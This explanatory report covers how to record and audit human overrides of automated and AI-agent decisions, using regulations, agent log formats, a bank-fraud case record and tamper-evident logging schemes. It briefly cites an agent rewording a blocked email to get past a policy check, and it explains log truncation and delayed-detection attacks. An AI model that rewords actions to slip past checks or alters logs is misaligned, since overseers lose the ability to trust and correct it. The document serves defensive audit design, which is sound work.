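UN guidance from 2025 covers data storage for vehicles with higher levels of automation. According to IGARR's *United Nations new regulation for emergency lane keeping system* (2025), their recorders should also store timestamped changes of control, and the guidance covers data on what the system sensed and decided. Such data would help show what the system was doing when the driver intervened, which a list of handovers does not.

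Medicines regulators have long worried about staff changing inconvenient test results. In the United States, 21 CFR Part 11 governs the electronic records that drug makers and others keep under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules. It requires a secure, computer-generated audit trail with the time of every action that creates, changes or deletes a record, and a change must not obscure the earlier information. A person who signs a record electronically must also state what the signature means, such as "approval" or "authorship". Stating the meaning prevents one of the confusions described earlier, in which a database records both approvals and overrides as "human decision".

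Suppose laboratory software calculates that a batch is 98.1% pure and an analyst changes the figure to 99.2%. Under Part 11, the reviewer would find both figures and the time of the change, but the audit-trail rule does not require the analyst to explain it. The EU's equivalent, Annex 11 to its guide on good manufacturing practice, calls for a documented reason when someone changes or deletes important data. A revision that the European Commission put out for consultation in July 2025 would strengthen this by having the system record who made the change and when, keep the old and new values, and prompt the user for a reason. No user should be able to edit the trail.

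These rules suit overrides that change a record, but they can miss overrides that leave it unchanged. If the analyst dismisses a warning that the sample may be contaminated and leaves the purity figure alone, the dismissal may not trigger an entry because no data changed. A reviewer would have the same difficulty as with a clinician who ignores an alert.

SEC Rule 17a-4, which governs how US securities brokers preserve records, is strongest on record integrity. Since a 2022 amendment, firms have been able to either keep electronic records in storage that nobody can rewrite or erase, or keep a complete, timestamped audit trail of every change and deletion, from which they can re-create the original. The trail must identify the person responsible where applicable. Brokers must keep many records for three or six years, far longer than the AI Act's minimum.

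Rule 17a-4 applies only to records that a firm has to keep. If no rule requires a broker to record why a trader dismissed a warning, as Citigroup's trader did, storing the firm's records securely does not ensure that the reason is among them.

### What AI agent products export

Makers of AI agents choose their own log formats. Two coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer, show what a commercial product can record about a human decision. The details come from their makers' documentation in late 2025.

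Claude Code, made by Anthropic, could export an event each time a user or a setting decided whether the agent could use a tool. The event contained the time, the tool's name, the decision ("accept" or "reject") and the source of the decision. The source showed whether the decision came from a setting or the user, whether the user had allowed the tool once or permanently, and whether a refusal was a rejection or an abort. Without the source, a reviewer could not tell an automatic acceptance from a human click.

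OpenAI's Codex exported a similar event, with values for "approved", "approved for session", "denied" and "abort", and a field that showed whether the decision came from the user or a setting. Neither product's decision event had a field for a reason. In both products, an administrator had to switch on the export, or the organisation would have had no central log of these decisions.

Neither decision event included the tool's full instructions. Both products attached those to a later event, written after the tool had run. So if a user refused a command that would have deleted a folder, the exported decision could show that they had refused a command but not which one. The conversation saved on the user's computer might fill this gap, if it still existed and the reviewer could get it. Neither product's list of events included a separate entry for a user interrupting an action under way.

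LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, came closer to recording a reason. Its human review component let a person approve, edit or reject a proposed action, and add a message when rejecting it. The message went into the conversation so that the agent could try something else. A message like "Use the test database instead" would help the agent, but a reviewer would have to guess whether the person had spotted a danger or just preferred another method.

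Vendors often change these formats. An organisation can test the release it uses by approving, rejecting and interrupting a harmless action, then checking what appears in its log.

### Who can demand the records

Reviewers need the right to see the records, and most of these rules give that right to a public authority. Under Article 21 of the AI Act, an authority can obtain the automatic logs that a provider controls by making a reasoned request. FDA inspectors can review and copy audit trails, and brokers must promptly give their records to the SEC when it asks. These powers let regulators check a firm's account against its records, whereas Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt could do so at OpenAI only as far as the company let them.

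The rules on access to a car's data are less settled. OICA's *National/Regional DSSAD requirements and need for harmonization* (2022), a submission from the carmakers' international association, pointed out that Regulation 157 lacks common rules on the availability, access and retrieval of recorder data. Meeting notes published by GlobalAutoRegs show that UN experts saw the recorder's main purpose as monitoring safety and identifying when the automated system was in control. They accepted that others might use the data to decide liability, but they did not design the requirements for that.

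People affected by a decision usually have weaker rights. Article 86 of the AI Act will entitle some of them to an explanation from the deployer of the AI system's role in the decision, but not to the log. Such an explanation would have been little use to people in the subpostmasters' position.

Independent reviewers do not fit clearly into any of these groups. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970 that VDE summarises would let third parties see logs only if they had permission and could guarantee secure storage and later deletion. These conditions are reasonable, but an organisation under review could use them to keep a reviewer out. Zhao advises buyers of AI agents to ask, before they sign, whether they or an auditor they appoint can obtain the records. Illinois SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028, but an auditor cannot examine reasons the company never recorded or logs that were deleted.

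### Rules and products compared

The table shows which fields each rule, guide or product includes. "No" means the text or format does not specify the field, though an organisation could still add it. Product entries describe the products' decision events or messages as documented in late 2025.

| Rule or product | Person | System's proposal | Human action | Reason | Time | System version | Protection against change |
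|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12, most systems | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| AI Act, Article 12, remote biometric identification | Those who verify the result | Matched input and database | No | No | Start and end of use | No | No |
| AESIA's guide (not binding) | Yes | Yes | Yes | In one example | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 24970, 2025 draft as summarised by VDE | Where privacy permits | No | Interventions trigger an entry | No | Yes | No | Access controls and backups |
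| IETF draft, July 2026 | The user the agent acts for | Requested action, without details | Authorisation decision | Only for withdrawals and remedies | Yes | No | Tamper-evident |
| UN Regulation 157 | No | Takeover requests | Yes | Chosen by the car | To the second | Yes | Yes |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | On signatures | Earlier value, if changed | Changes to records | No | Yes | No | Secure audit trail |
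| EU Annex 11, 2025 consultation text | Yes | Earlier value, if changed | Changes to data | Yes | Yes | No | Users cannot edit the trail |
| SEC Rule 17a-4, audit-trail option | Where applicable | Original record, if changed | Changes to records | No | Yes | No | Original can be re-created |
| Claude Code | Account | Tool name | Accept, reject or abort | No | Yes | Optional | No |
| Codex | Account, when available | Tool name | Approve, deny or abort | No | Yes | Yes | No |
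| LangChain's human review | No | Tool and its instructions | Approve, edit or reject | Optional message to the agent | No | No | No |

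## A minimum override record, field by field

None of these rules and products specifies everything the reviewer in the payment case needs. The field set below combines parts of several published proposals and fills some gaps between them. It is also a proposal, and nobody has tested it as a whole, but there is no agreed standard to adopt instead. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors, write that governance mechanisms for AI agents are only beginning to emerge and that practices vary considerably in maturity.

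A field belongs in the minimum record only if a reviewer could not answer one of the seven questions without it. This keeps the record short and limits the personal data in it. For example, the customer's name can stay in the payment system, where the reviewer can look it up using an identifier.

### Identifiers

The event identifier labels the officer's release, and a separate decision identifier labels the model's hold. The record needs both because one hold can lead to several human actions. An officer may try to release a payment, find that another control blocks it, and succeed an hour later. If both attempts shared one identifier, the reviewer could not tell which attempt a reason belonged to.

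Failed attempts need their own log entries. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a policy check blocks an agent's email. The agent rewrites the email, a person approves the new version, and the agent sends it. If the log contains only the second attempt, an auditor cannot tell whether the email was ordinary or had been reworded to get round the policy.

The payment system creates the correlation identifier when the payment arrives, and every other system copies it. Zhao illustrates its use with a constructed case. An authorisation server records a person's approval of an email at 10:02:11, the agent's log records the sending at 10:02:14, and the mail gateway records the delivery at 10:02:15. The recipient and the attachment's hash match in all three records, so the email complied with the firm's policy. For another email, the agent's entry has no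 correlation identifier and the firm has lost the authorisation server's log for that hour. Zhao classifies this case as "undecidable" instead of "violation", because the lost log may have contained an approval.

The log software gives each entry a sequence number as it arrives. If entry 18,205 follows entry 18,203, entry 18,204 is missing. An event that never reached the log leaves no gap. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026), a working paper without tests, recommends that a separate gateway assign the numbers. Even then, the numbers give the order of arrival, which differs from the order of events if one system sends its entries late.

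### The system and its proposal

The fraud model, the bank's release policy and the case software can all change on different days, so each needs its own version number. Suppose the policy in March was to hold payments that scored 0.80 or more, and the bank raised the threshold to 0.95 in April. A reviewer who applied the current policy to a March payment that scored 0.91 would wrongly conclude that the software should not have held it. Version numbers help only if the bank keeps every version and nobody can change a setting without creating a new one.

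The proposal field contains the hold, the score and a reference to a stored copy of the model's inputs. Officers sometimes override a model because they think it used wrong information, and the reviewer cannot check this from the score alone. The inputs are also needed to rerun the model.

The officer may have seen less than the model produced, so the record should also include what was on the screen. A screenshot would capture this, but it could also include customer details that the reviewer does not need. The bank can instead record the version of the screen layout and the values that filled it, and redraw the screen later. Citigroup's pop-up showed why the record should distinguish text that was visible at once from text that required scrolling. The record should also give the time the officer opened the case.

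### The act and the person

The action has its own field, separate from the reason, and comes from a short list, such as "release", "confirm hold" or "change". Health software sometimes mixes the two. The "overrideReasons" list in HL7's *2022 CDC Clinical Practice Guideline for Prescribing Opioids Implementation Guide* includes "Cancel Order" and "Accept Suggestion", which are actions. An analyst who counted every entry from this list as an override would also count some acceptances.

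The feedback format for CDS Hooks can't distinguish a clinician who rejects the advice without giving a reason from one who just dismisses the card. HL7's *StructureDefinition CDSHooksFeedback* allows two outcomes, "accepted" and "overridden". Vetter (2020), in *Using OverrideReason / Feedback outside suggestion*, a forum discussion of the specification, explains that "overridden" with a reason means that the clinician rejected the advice, while "overridden" without one means that the clinician dismissed the card. Separate values for "rejected" and "dismissed" would record the difference even when no reason is given.

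The record also needs the action's exact arguments, the details that determine its effect. For a payment, these are the amount, currency, receiving account and timing. Nian and colleagues point out that a log can cover an action without making it recoverable, for example by showing that an agent queried a database but omitting the query. The case system should record what the officer released, and the payment system should separately record what it sent. If someone changed the receiving account after the release, the two entries would differ. Brömme lists comparing the two among the checks an auditor should be able to make.

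The record needs the staff number of the person who made the override, the role they held at the time and their authority for that particular act. A job title is not enough, because two duty officers may have different limits. The bank's authorisation system should write the authority field at the moment of release, including the limit it applied. The field will still be wrong if the person's authority has been withdrawn but nobody has entered the change in the system.

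### Times and outcomes

The record needs separate times for the hold, the opening of the case, the saving of the reason and the release. With a single timestamp, a reviewer cannot tell how long the officer had to decide or whether the reason was saved before the release.

It also needs the source of those times, because clocks in different systems show different times. If one clock may be off by up to *e*₁ seconds and another by up to *e*₂, the reviewer can be sure of the order of two events only if their recorded times differ by more than *e*₁ + *e*₂. Suppose the case system records a release at 14:06:12 and the payment system records the transfer at 14:06:15. If each clock is accurate to within one second, the release came first. If each may be off by two seconds, the money could have left before the officer released it. Brömme's design leaves secure time sources to the surrounding systems,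 so a bank that adopted it would still have to choose a clock and record its accuracy.

The outcome usually becomes known later, so it goes into new entries that cite the event identifier. "No complaint so far" and "confirmed genuine" should be different outcomes, because otherwise every undiscovered fraud would count as a good override.

### Designing the reason codes

The entries in a code list have to be distinct enough that two officers would choose the same one for the same case. Entries in clinical lists often overlap. The reasons for overriding allergy alerts that Poly and colleagues collected include "patient tolerated before" and "patient took previously without allergic reaction", and at least four studies report both. A prescriber could choose either for the same patient, so the separate totals mean little.

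Distinct codes also help the organisation repair the software, because a single code such as "not relevant" would not show which repair an alert needs. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes two kinds of alert that prescribers overrode more than 90% of the time. One warned about two blood thinners prescribed within 14 days of each other, even if the patient was not taking them together. The other warned about two drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm, even if a recent test was normal or the prescriber had already arranged one. The first alert needs a different time window, and the second needs access to the patient's test results.

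The bank in the payment case might use the following eight codes.

| Code | Definition | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Verified with customer | After the hold, the officer called the customer on the number on file, and the customer confirmed the amount and payee | Telephone records |
| Known payee | The customer has paid this account before without a dispute | Payment history |
| Document seen | The officer saw an invoice or contract that matches the payment | The stored document |
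| Wrong data | The model used incorrect or outdated information | The model's inputs and the customer's file |
| Already cleared | Another officer has reviewed this payment | The earlier event |
| Instructed | Someone else told the officer to release it; name required | The person named |
| Urgent, not verified | The officer judged delay to be worse than the risk of fraud | The deadline |
| Other | None of the above; text required | Depends on the text |

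Each of the first seven is a claim that someone can test, unlike "officer approved release". "Instructed" is on the list because people sometimes override software on other people's advice. In the study by Slight and colleagues, prescribers explained "other" in 18 cases, and in six of them they said another healthcare provider had recommended the drug.

The reason code "Urgent, not verified" gives a hurried officer a truthful option. Without it, an officer who has checked nothing must choose a false code or write an explanation under "other". Officers may still avoid it, especially if the bank punishes those who use it.

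The software has to require text when someone chooses "Other", because most of the prescribers who chose it in Slight's study typed nothing. Required text can still be meaningless, so someone should read these entries regularly and add a new code when the same explanation keeps appearing. The people who will use the list should also see it before it goes live. AHRQ (2025), a US agency for healthcare research, asked interviewees for feedback on the initial terms in its taxonomy of override reasons for clinical software. A bank could also have two officers separately code the same 20 past cases and rewrite any code on which they often disagree.

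The list of reason codes needs a version number, and each code must keep its meaning within a version. If the bank decided in May that an incoming call also counts as verification, a reviewer would still have to judge an officer's choice in March by the March definition.

The software saves the code and note with the time of writing, then locks them. If the officer later remembers something or wants to correct a mistake, they add a new entry with its own author and time.

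### Why acceptances belong in the log

A log that contains only overrides gives a count but not a rate. Suppose one officer released 40 of 400 held payments in March and another released 10 of 12. Their override rates were 10% and 83%, but the log would show only the 40 and 10 releases, which makes the first officer seem much more willing to overrule the model.

The choice of denominator matters just as much in real data. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that a hospital's physicians overrode 6,551 alerts, which was 92.3% of the 7,098 they received but only about seven for every 100 drug orders. Calculating the 92.3% figure requires knowing about the 547 alerts that the physicians did not override.

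An investigation may concern outputs that people accepted. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical health system whose AI assistant drafts notes after patients' visits. Several patients receive late follow-up care, and the safety team wants to know how often clinicians accepted the drafts with minimal edits. A log of only the rejected drafts would not show this.

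An entry for an acceptance needs the identifiers, the versions, the person, the action and the time, but usually no reason. Holds that nobody reviewed need a separate label. If officers release 20 of 100 held payments, confirm 30 holds and never open the other 50 cases, they have overridden 40% of the holds they decided on. Counting the unopened cases as acceptances would lower that rate to 20%.

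### The payment case record

Here is the full record of the release. All times are UTC on 3 March 2026.

| Field | Entry | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| Event identifier | OV-5512 | Case system |
| Decision overridden | HOLD-2093 | Fraud model's software |
| Correlation identifier | PAY-7731 | Payment system |
| Sequence number | 18,204 | Log software |
| Versions | Fraud model 7.2, release policy 12, case system 3.18 | Case system |
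| Proposal | Hold at 14:02:08, score 0.91, inputs stored as IN-2093 | Fraud model's software |
| Screen | Layout 41, opened 14:04:31: "Score 0.91. New payee. Unusual amount." Menu of reasons without definitions | Case system |
| Action | Release, 14:06:12 | Case system |
| Exact arguments | EUR 48,000, in full, immediately, to account A-3306 | Case system |
| Person and role | Staff number 2207, duty officer | Login system |
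| Authority | Releases up to EUR 50,000, valid at 14:06:12 | Authorisation system |
| Clock | Bank's time server, each system accurate to within one second | Case system |
| Reason code | "Verified with customer", list version 4, saved 14:06:09 | Officer |
| Note | "Customer confirmed. Payment late because of hospital stay." Saved 14:06:09 | Officer |
| Hash of previous entry | 7c1e… (shortened), for detecting later changes | Log software |

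Four later entries cite OV-5512.

| Sequence number | Time | Entry | Writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18,205 | 3 March, 14:06:15 | Sent EUR 48,000 to account A-3306 | Payment system |
| 18,790 | 5 March, 09:40 | Customer disputes the payment | Fraud team |
| 20,566 | 11 March, 16:05 | Fraud confirmed | Fraud team |
| 63,480 | 4 August, 10:30 | "The customer rang me about the payment. I asked for her date of birth." | Officer, in interview |

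### Reconstructing the release

The reviewer starts by collecting every entry that carries PAY-7731. At 14:02:08, version 7.2 of the model scored the payment 0.91. Version 12 of the bank's policy required a hold at 0.80 or above, so the software followed the policy when it held the payment.

The officer opened the case at 14:04:31 and released the payment 101 seconds later. The screen showed the officer that the payee was new and the amount unusual. The authorisation system confirmed a limit of EUR 50,000, which covered the payment. Three seconds after the release, the payment system sent the same amount to the same account, so nobody had altered the instruction in between.

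The officer saved the reason before the release and two days before the customer disputed the payment. To test the reason, the reviewer needs the telephone records. The records do not carry the correlation identifier, so the reviewer searches by the officer's extension and the time. Suppose they show an incoming call from 14:03:20 to 14:05:47, from a number the bank did not have on file for the customer.

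That call fits the officer's statement in August, but the chosen code was wrong because version 4 of the list required the officer to call the number on file before using "Verified with customer". The menu showed the codes without their definitions, so the officer may have believed the call was enough. If so, the bank has to correct its menu as well as the officer's practice.

The records do not identify the caller, although a call from an unknown number about a minute after the hold is suspicious. They also cannot show whether the officer asked for a date of birth or believed the answer. The reviewer would need a recording of the call to check whether the officer asked, and can only form a judgement about whether the officer believed the answer.

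### Removing one field at a time

Nian and colleagues prove that a reviewer can decide whether someone complied with a rule only if the relevant entries together let the reviewer recover every field the rule needs. For example, the rule "an officer may release a payment only within their authority" needs the amount, the officer and the officer's authority at the time.

Because *R* uses all the entries together, deleting a field from one entry may do no harm. For example, if the override entry lacked the amount, the reviewer could get it from the payment system, as long as the correlation identifier still linked the two. The following table assumes that no other record supplies the missing field.

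| Field removed | Question the reviewer can no longer answer |
|---|---|
| Event identifier | Which act does the officer's later statement explain? |
| Decision overridden | Which output did the officer overrule, if the model scored the payment twice? |
| Correlation identifier | Which entries in the other systems concern this payment? |
| Sequence number | Is an entry missing just before or after this one? |
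| Model version | Which model produced the score? |
| Policy version | Did a score of 0.91 require a hold? |
| Proposal and inputs | What did the model recommend, and did it use correct data? |
| Screen | Could the officer see that the payee was new? |
| Action | Did the officer release the payment or confirm the hold? |
| Exact arguments | Did the bank send the payment that the officer released? |
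| Person and role | Who made the decision? |
| Authority | Was the officer allowed to release EUR 48,000? |
| Time of release | How long did the officer have the case open? |
| Clock | Did the release come before the transfer? |
| Reason code and note | What justification did the officer give at the time? |
| Time of the reason | Did the officer write it before learning of the fraud? |
| Code list version | Did an incoming call count as verification? |
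| Outcome | Did the override cause a loss? |
| Hash of previous entry | Has someone changed an earlier entry? |

A missing answer does not prove misconduct. If the authority field is blank, the reviewer cannot tell from it whether the officer had authority. Zhao advises auditors to report such a question as undecidable, name the record that would have settled it, and treat the loss of a log as a separate finding about record-keeping.

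### What else the reviewer needs

The record refers to documents and systems that the bank must also supply. For the payment case, the reviewer should receive:

- version 4 of the code list, with its definitions and the dates when it was in force
- version 12 of the release policy, and the approvals for any changes to it
- version 7.2 of the model in a form that someone can run, with the stored inputs and screen layout 41
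- the relevant payment, telephone and authorisation records, directly from the teams that run those systems
- the entries for other held payments in the same period, including the holds that officers confirmed
- access to the officer, the officer's supervisor and someone who maintains the fraud model

The interviews are essential however good the record is. In another of Ojewale and colleagues' scenarios, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. With a full audit trail, the bank doesn't have to reconstruct versions, settings and approvals from memory, but it still has to analyse logs and interview staff to find out why the customer got bad advice. Because of choice blindness, the reviewer should interview the officer before showing them the record.

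The bank and the reviewer should also agree on the test before anyone reads the evidence. Zhao recommends specifying the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, which records are required and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. This makes it harder for the bank to decide, after seeing the telephone records, that an incoming call had been acceptable.

### How three published proposals compare

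*Auditable Agents* organises its requirements around five things an auditor must establish: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. These cover most of the reviewer's questions, and Nian and colleagues say that "a human override still needs provenance". However, their record model does not require a field for a stated reason or for the contents of the screen. It also covers only rules that a machine can check, such as whether an approval came before an action, and not questions such as whether the officer verified the customer properly.

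Nian and colleagues offer some evidence that detailed records need not slow software down. A tool that checks an agent's actions before they run, and writes a signed record of each, added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive checks. Members of the same research group built the tool, and the figure excludes the time a person spends choosing a reason. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet fully audited any deployed system.

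Ojewale and colleagues' scheme mainly covers the life of a model, from its training data to its deployment and later changes. Every event has an identifier, a time, a system, an actor, a type, references to the model, dataset and deployment, and hashes. The details of an override would go into a free-form field, so two banks could follow the scheme and record different details. The scheme is stricter about governance decisions, and requires an owner, a rationale, a scope and any conditions for an approval or a waiver of a normal control.

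A waiver resembles an override, but it can cover thousands of later cases, while the officer's release covered one payment. The two kinds of record work well together because the override record shows that version 7.2 was running on 3 March, and the lifecycle log shows who approved it and on what evidence. Ojewale and colleagues also allow industries to add required fields to their scheme, so a banking version could include the fields proposed here.

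The Regulatory Review's essay sets four requirements for a case that an outsider can reconstruct:

- **An audit trail**, with the input, the output, the action and any human edits, all timestamped.
- **The system in force**, with the model or build, its instructions, its key settings and approvals for material changes.
- **A chain of reliance**, showing which inputs shaped the outcome and where they came from.
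- **An accountability and learning record**, with the owner responsible for review, the checks that took place, monitoring results for the period, and the rationale for any later changes.

The payment record stores the model's inputs but not their origins, so it leaves out part of the chain of reliance. If the officer had chosen "Wrong data", the reviewer would need to know where that data came from, so a bank with many such overrides should also record the data's source. The essay calls for a rationale when the organisation changes the system afterwards, but not when a person overrides a single output.

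None of the three proposals includes a copy of what the person saw, so the screen field is the least established part of this record. It may also be the hardest to implement, because the bank has to preserve old screen layouts as well as data.

Zhao outlines an experiment to test whether such a set of fields is sufficient, but nobody has run it. Researchers would create a complete set of records containing known violations, then delete fields or whole entries and ask reviewers for a verdict. They would count the correct verdicts, the correct answers of "undecidable" and the false accusations, and measure how long each check took. A field that researchers could remove without changing any of these results would not belong in a minimum record.

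## What tamper-evident logs prove and what they cannot

The last field in the payment record holds the hash of the previous entry. Adding such a field to every entry makes the log a **hash chain**, the basis of most tamper-evident logs. With keys, time-stamps and outside parties, a hash chain can show that nobody has changed an entry since a known time. It cannot show that every override was logged, for reasons given in a proof from October 2026.

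### A chain of four entries

The payment case can be simplified to four entries. The hashes in the table are invented and have only four characters each. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes, which software usually displays as 64 characters.

| Entry | Content | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| *r*₁, score | The fraud model scores PAY-7731 at 0.91 | *h*₁ = a94f |
| *r*₂, hold | The software holds the payment | *h*₂ = 7c1e |
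| *r*₃, override | Staff number 2207 lifts the hold, "Verified with customer" | *h*₃ = 03b8 |
| *r*₄, release | The payment system sends EUR 48,000 to account A-3306 | *h*₄ = d52a |

The software computes each hash from the previous hash and the new entry:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ).

H is the hash function, ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and *h*₀ is an agreed starting value, such as a row of zeros. Nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. Each hash depends on its own entry and the previous hash, so *h*₄ depends on all four entries. A reviewer checks the chain by recomputing every hash from the entries and comparing the results with the stored hashes.

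Suppose someone at the bank edits the score in *r*₁ from 0.91 to 0.61 to make the override look more reasonable. The first hash the reviewer computes no longer matches a94f. If the editor replaces a94f with the new value, the second entry's hash no longer matches, then the third's, so the editor has to replace every hash to the end of the log.

Deleting the override fails in the same way, because entry *r*₄ would then follow *r*₂, and H(7c1e ‖ *r*₄) does not equal d52a. Swapping *r*₃ and *r*₄, to make it look as if the money left before the officer acted, changes both their hashes.

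But someone can delete *r*₃ and *r*₄ together. The hashes of the two remaining entries, a94f and 7c1e, are still correct, and the log now shows a payment that the bank held and never released. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026), a paper about software that screens plans for editing genomes, points out that every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. A reviewer who has only the chain therefore cannot tell whether someone has removed entries from the end. The last entry is also easy to alter, because someone who edits *r*₄ has only one hash to replace.

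A forger can rebuild the whole chain because the formula contains no secret. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) found that their recorder for AI agents took a median of about 48 microseconds to write a chained entry. At that speed, rebuilding a million entries would take less than a minute. Ali and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their software, where one administrator controls both the log and the program that checks it.

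### Keys and signatures

The writer can make rebuilding harder by adding a tag to each entry that only the holder of a secret key can compute. This tag is a **message authentication code**, or MAC:

*z*ᵢ = MAC(*K*, *h*ᵢ), where *K* is the key.

Someone who edits the log without *K* can compute new hashes but not the matching tags. However, the reviewer needs *K* to check the tags, and anyone with *K* can also forge them.

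A **digital signature** avoids this by using a pair of keys. The writer signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which cannot create signatures. If the case system and the payment system each have their own private key, the reviewer can also check which of them wrote an entry.

Neither method detects when someone deletes records from the end of a log, because the tags or signatures on *r*₁ and *r*₂ remain valid after *r*₃ and *r*₄ are deleted. The methods also do not prevent a key holder from altering the log. An administrator who can use the case system's private key can change "Verified with customer" to "Known payee", rebuild the chain and sign it again.

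### Destroying old keys

An intruder who takes over the computer that writes the log also gets the log's key. **Forward security** protects the entries written before the break-in by replacing the key after each entry and destroying the old one. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee with first defining the property that audit logs need, in work from 1997. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, combined forward security with a hash chain.

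An earlier conference version, Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the steps. In slightly simplified form, the logging computer and a trusted machine elsewhere share a first key, *A*₁. The computer uses *A*₁ to make the tag for *r*₁, calculates the next key as

*A*ᵢ₊₁ = H(*A*ᵢ),

and erases *A*₁. It repeats this for every entry.

An intruder who breaks in after the fourth entry finds *A*₅. Forging a tag for the override requires *A*₃, and the intruder cannot run the hash function backwards to get it. The trusted machine still has *A*₁, so it can calculate every key in turn and check every tag. The computer also encrypts each entry with a key derived from *A*ᵢ, which stops the intruder from reading old entries and lets the trusted machine give a reviewer access to selected ones.

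Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that after the break-in, the intruder controls what the computer writes, and that the method can reveal deletions but not prevent them. They also say it is only worth using where the computer cannot send each entry straight to the trusted machine over a fast and reliable connection. This condition matters more now than in the 1990s, because a bank's systems are nearly always connected. A bank can copy each entry to another machine as it is written, while a vehicle or a portable medical device may have to keep its own log for days.

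Forward security also depends on the old keys actually being deleted. A bank that secretly kept *A*₁ could rewrite the entire log, so the method protects the bank against intruders but gives a reviewer less protection against tampering by the bank itself.

Ma and Tsudik describe two attacks that remain possible even when the keys are gone. In a **truncation attack**, the intruder deletes the newest entries, such as *r*₃ and *r*₄. Schneier and Kelsey's design ends each log with a closing entry, which the intruder cannot forge as the third entry without *A*₃, so the deletion becomes detectable once the log should have closed. Until then, the shortened log could mean that nothing more was recorded. The intruder has to prevent new entries, however, because the next valid one would also need *A*₃.

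A **delayed detection attack** works when a reviewer has the trusted machine check only the newest tag. The intruder edits *r*₃, recalculates *h*₃ and *h*₄, leaves their old tags unchanged, and adds a fifth entry with a valid tag made from *A*₅. The newest tag passes, but checking the tag on *r*₃ would expose the edit.

Ma and Tsudik's remedy is to combine each new signature or tag with a single running one and erase the separate ones. The combined signature or tag is valid only if every entry is present and unchanged, but in the basic scheme a reviewer has to process the whole log to check one entry. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) addressed another drawback of the original design by combining forward security with public verification, so a reviewer can check the log without the secrets of the machine that writes it.

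### Proving when an entry existed

An organisation that controls its own clock can put any time it likes in an entry. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to time-stamp a digital document*, proposed that a separate service certify the time. The bank would send the service *h*₃, which reveals neither the customer's name nor the officer's note. The service would add the date and time, sign the result and return it. A time-stamp of 14:06 on 3 March would show that the officer's reason existed by then, almost two days before the customer disputed the payment.

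A time-stamp gives the latest time the entry could have been written. It shows that nobody back-dated the entry, but it does not show how long the entry had existed before the bank sent its hash, or whether the officer really spoke to the customer.

A dishonest service could still sign a false time, so Haber and Stornetta linked the time-stamps to one another. Each certificate contains its number, the time, the client's number, the client's hash and data from the previous certificate. The service also tells each client who came next.

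Suppose the bank persuades the service in May to issue a certificate dated 3 March. A suspicious reviewer can ask the next client served on 3 March for their certificate, which should contain the bank's hash. It won't, because the service issued that certificate two months before the bank's request. To hide the backdating, the service would have to invent a series of certificates longer than the reviewer is willing to check.

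Their second solution needs no central service. The document's hash determines, through a random-looking calculation, which *k* other clients must sign it and the time. If a fraction *ε* of all clients would sign a false time, a forger has to try about

(1/*ε*)ᵏ

versions of the document before the calculation picks only dishonest clients. With one client in ten dishonest and ten signatures required, that is ten billion versions.

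Records may have to outlast the method that protects them. As computers improve, someone may learn to forge old signatures or find two documents with the same hash. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) recommends using a newer method to stamp the document and its old certificate together before the old method fails. This corrects an earlier paper by Haber and Stornetta, which suggested renewing only the certificate. If someone can find a second document with the same hash, a certificate renewed on its own fits both documents.

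### Checkpoints outside the bank's control

A checkpoint can expose tampering even by an operator that holds every key. At 15:00 on 3 March, the bank might send its external auditor the message "4 entries, last hash d52a". If someone at the bank later edits one of those entries and rebuilds the chain, the fourth hash will differ from the auditor's. If someone cuts the log to two entries, there will be no fourth hash. The log keeps growing, so the auditor needs the count to know which hash to compare.

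Entries written since the last checkpoint can still be changed. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate that a system with one event per second and a checkpoint after every 100 events leaves a window of 100 seconds. To protect an override record, a checkpoint should come before anyone has a motive to change the entry. A daily checkpoint would have protected the officer's reason from anyone who wanted to alter it after the customer complained on 5 March, but not from an officer who noticed the mistake at 14:10 and could get help from someone in the IT department.

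The operator might also delay a checkpoint after noticing a problem, so the outside party should know when to expect each one and ask about any that are late.

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare several places to put a checkpoint, including a time-stamping authority, a log that outsiders can inspect, and a public blockchain, which is a shared ledger that no single organisation controls. They built their system on a blockchain because, they argue, every other method requires the two sides in a dispute to have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. They accept that where the two sides have agreed, a time-stamping authority or an inspectable log may be cheaper and simpler. A bank already has auditors and regulators, so it has little need for a blockchain. Two companies whose AI agents deal with each other without a contract may have more use for one.

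Wherever the checkpoint is stored, the bank still has to keep the log. If the bank loses the entries, the auditor's hash shows that a log existed, but nobody can recover the contents from the hash.

### Checking one entry among millions

With a hash chain, a reviewer needs the override, the hash before it and every later entry to confirm that the override belongs to the log whose latest hash is d52a. This is easy with four entries, but with a large log it means handing over a great deal of data, much of it about other customers.

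A **Merkle tree**, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, reduces the amount. The software hashes each entry separately, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains:

*a* = H(*r*₁), *b* = H(*r*₂), *c* = H(*r*₃), *d* = H(*r*₄)

*left* = H(*a* ‖ *b*), *right* = H(*c* ‖ *d*)

*root* = H(*left* ‖ *right*).

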